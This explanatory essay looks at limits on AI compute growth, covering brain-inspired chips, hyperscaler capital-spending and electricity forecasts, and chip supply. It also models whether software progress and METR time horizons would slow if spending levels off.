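"Brain-inspired" hardware covers two ideas that engineers can use separately. One is to compute with pulses, so that a circuit uses energy only when a signal arrives. The other is to keep each weight next to the circuit that uses it, as a synapse does. The calculation of a 207-fold limit does not cover chips that compute inside their memory, so such chips could in principle exceed it.

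IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 used both ideas. It had a million artificial neurons and 256 million synapses, and it ran on about 70 milliwatts. IBM measured 46 billion synaptic operations per joule. An H100 performs about 30 times as many 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 is eight years newer and does a different kind of operation, but the comparison shows that TrueNorth used little power mainly because it did little computation, rather than because it was highly efficient.

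Intel's Hala Point system, announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and uses up to 2,600 watts. Reaching 10^14 synapses would take about 800 of these systems, which together would need about 2 megawatts, 100,000 times as much power as a brain.

IBM's best result came from a chip that doesn't use pulses. NorthPole, which the company described in 2023, does ordinary low-precision arithmetic and keeps all its weights on the chip. In an image-recognition test, it processed 25 times as many pictures per joule as an NVIDIA chip with transistors of a similar generation. This large gain came from shorter wires. But NorthPole holds only 224 megabytes, so a model with a trillion 4-bit weights would need more than 2,000 chips, and much of the data would again have to travel between them.

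These results support putting memory closer to the circuits that do arithmetic, which makers of ordinary chips are also trying to do. They give little reason to expect that imitating neurons will by itself make chips as efficient as brains.

### How many more chips?

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Together with SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, they plan to spend up to $828 billion this year. Four of the five invested more in the third quarter than their operations earned in cash (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*), so they increasingly have to borrow.

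Most analysts expect growth in AI capital spending to slow soon. JPMorgan predicts that AI-related capital spending will nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then level off (Bloomberg, *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau*, 2026). Goldman Sachs expects the largest companies to spend 50 percent more in 2027, while the research firm Entext expects an increase of about 25 percent. For 2028, Morgan Stanley forecasts 12 percent growth in spending by cloud companies, while Capital Economics forecasts a fall of about 10 percent in AI investment (文, *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近*, 2026). *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (聯合新聞網, 2026) reports that the software company Oracle expects its capital spending to fall in its 2029 financial year.

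If spending on chips levelled off, the stock of chips would keep growing for a while. Suppose a company doubles its purchases every year, then holds them steady, and each chip lasts five years. Its stock would still grow 2.6-fold over the next four years, even if chips did not improve, because new chips would replace the much smaller purchases of earlier years.

Electricity is another constraint. The International Energy Agency (IEA) report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3 percent of world demand, up from 485 in 2025. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* expects consumption by AI-focused data centres to triple over the same period. If chip efficiency also improves at its usual rate, rising 3.6-fold in those five years, the computing done in AI-focused centres would grow about 11-fold,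 or 1.6-fold per year. By comparison, the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

JPMorgan's forecast implies faster growth, with the industry building 151 gigawatts of data centres between 2027 and 2031 for $7 trillion. At full power, they would use about 1,320 terawatt-hours a year, nearly three times the increase the IEA expects by 2030. The forecasts are hard to reconcile unless much of that capacity opens late or runs well below full power. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, memory and advanced chip packaging among the bottlenecks.

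Chip production is still growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that chipmakers had delivered AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s by the start of 2026. Epoch AI also found that Broadcom shipped another 2 million TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, in the third quarter, twice as many as in the previous quarter. Some of this growth came from using factories that had made other products. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Redwood Research guessed that AI chips took up about 15 percent of the relevant factory capacity in May 2025. Using all of it would increase production less than sevenfold, and any further growth would require new factories.

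Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in computing also adds about a year between starting a project and releasing a product, so investors who want to see results before paying for the next step must wait longer each time. Lengthening training runs will soon stop helping as well. Epoch AI found that runs had lengthened about 1.4-fold per year since 2020, which would bring them to the economic limit of nine months around 2027.

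### Two cases for the next ten years

Suppose that spending on the largest training runs keeps growing 2.6-fold per year and price-performance 1.35-fold. Training compute then grows 3.5-fold per year, and after ten years it has grown by a factor of

3.5^10 ≈ 280,000.

If spending stops growing and only price-performance improves, the factor is

1.35^10 ≈ 20.

To make up the difference, software would have to provide an extra factor of 2.6 per year, or about 14,000 over the decade. If software has been improving threefold per year, it would have to improve 7.8-fold per year, or 26-fold if it has been improving tenfold.

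The next table uses threefold as the starting rate. In its last row, software progress slows by the same proportion as training compute growth, which falls to 24 percent of its former rate on a logarithmic scale.

| Ten-year case | Growth in training compute | Gain from software | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps growing | 280,000-fold | 59,000-fold | 16 billion-fold |
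| Spending stops growing, software makes up the difference | 20-fold | 810 million-fold | 16 billion-fold |
| Spending stops growing, software continues at the same rate | 20-fold | 59,000-fold | 1.2 million-fold |
| Spending stops growing, software slows in proportion | 20-fold | 14-fold | 280-fold |

The first case can't last a decade. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the cost of AI computing, estimates that the computing equipment at a site in Abilene, Texas, will cost $22 billion to $28 billion. If costs grew 2.6-fold per year, a comparable project ten years later would cost about $340 trillion, roughly three times what the world economy now produces in a year. Assuming slightly slower growth, the essay estimates that a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which it calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030.

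The second case may be too pessimistic about hardware, because spending could keep growing with the economy or with AI companies' revenue. Even 20 percent annual growth would raise the increase in training compute from 20-fold to about 125-fold. But most of the uncertainty in the table comes from software. If spending stops growing, the result after ten years could differ more than 4,000-fold depending on whether software progress keeps its pace or slows with hardware.

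### Does software slow down when spending does?

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) expect AI progress to slow. They forecast METR's "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that AI completes half the time. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, while the computing power OpenAI used for research and training grew steadily.

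Whitfill and colleagues' model uses the same formula for software progress as the feedback argument, but with the computing used for experiments in place of research effort. If that computing grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of software settles at λ/β times that rate. Halving the growth rate of computing therefore eventually halves the growth rates of software and the time horizon. In a version of the model where human researchers also matter, halving the growth rate of computing slowed the horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

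The model is valid only if each tenfold increase in training compute lengthens the horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. The relationship held fairly well over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, with some levelling off at the top. This supports the link between training compute and ability when software stays the same, but it doesn't test the assumption that experiments, rather than the number or skill of researchers, determine how fast software improves. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast fails if AI researchers can do much more with the same experiments.

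Under OpenAI's own spending plans, growth in computing slows from about 2028. In the model, this slowdown delays AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. If the levelling off among the largest models is real, the delays would be longer.

The slowdown would not be immediate. In the ten-year case above, if λ is 1, software improves about 47-fold after spending stops growing, rather than 14-fold, because its growth slows gradually. Redwood Research guessed that growth in computing would slow by about 2029 and that AI progress would slow two or three years later.

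Recent history fits the model less well. METR later found that time horizons had doubled about every four months since 2024, although growth in computing had not sped up to match. The move to large-scale reinforcement learning may explain this. If so, a new training method can raise the rate of progress for a few years without faster growth in computing, but the effect may fade once companies have scaled the method up.

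People who expect software to take over as the main source of progress rely mainly on the feedback argument, in which AI does the research and each improvement makes it a more productive researcher. They can also point to how much software has already contributed. Redwood Research attributed most progress in the two years before May 2025 to software, and thought that a model trained with GPT-4's compute and the newest methods would not be much worse than o3. The Claude models of 2026 that used less than 10^26 FLOP are further evidence of software's contribution. However, companies found those methods while their compute for experiments was growing several-fold per year, so this evidence doesn't show what they would have found without that growth.

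Growing budgets pay for researchers as well as chips. A company whose budget stops growing will probably hire more slowly, so human labour can't easily replace the chips it didn't buy, though AI labour might.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is more optimistic about hardware, arguing that computing, investment, data and electricity could all keep growing at their recent rates until 2030. If the pace changes, it says, the most likely reasons are changes in investor sentiment or regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research. Bengio and colleagues think progress could plausibly slow, continue or accelerate dramatically by 2030.

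### What each side would expect by 2030

If JPMorgan is right about spending, the predictions of the two views will start to differ in 2028. Those who think software progress depends on growth in computing would expect the annual compute-efficiency gain to shrink within two or three years. If growth in computing fell from 3.5-fold to 1.35-fold per year and software progress had slowed in proportion, a time horizon that had doubled every seven months would take about 29 months to double. Over two years it would grow 1.8-fold instead of 11-fold.

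People who expect software to become the main source of progress would predict that the length of tasks AI can complete will keep doubling every seven months or faster while companies' research computing grows slowly. They would also expect AI to choose and run most experiments, and companies to need fewer or smaller experiments for each improvement. Faster progress alone would not prove them right, because companies might still be installing chips ordered before spending levelled off.

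It may still be unclear by 2030 whether software progress depends on growing computing. If growth in computing slows in 2028 and the effect on software takes two or three years to appear, most of it would come in 2030 or 2031. If Epoch AI is right that spending can keep growing, there may be no slowdown to observe. In the meantime, researchers could compare companies. If software progress does depend on growing computing, it should be faster at companies that are adding chips quickly than at equally skilled companies that are not.
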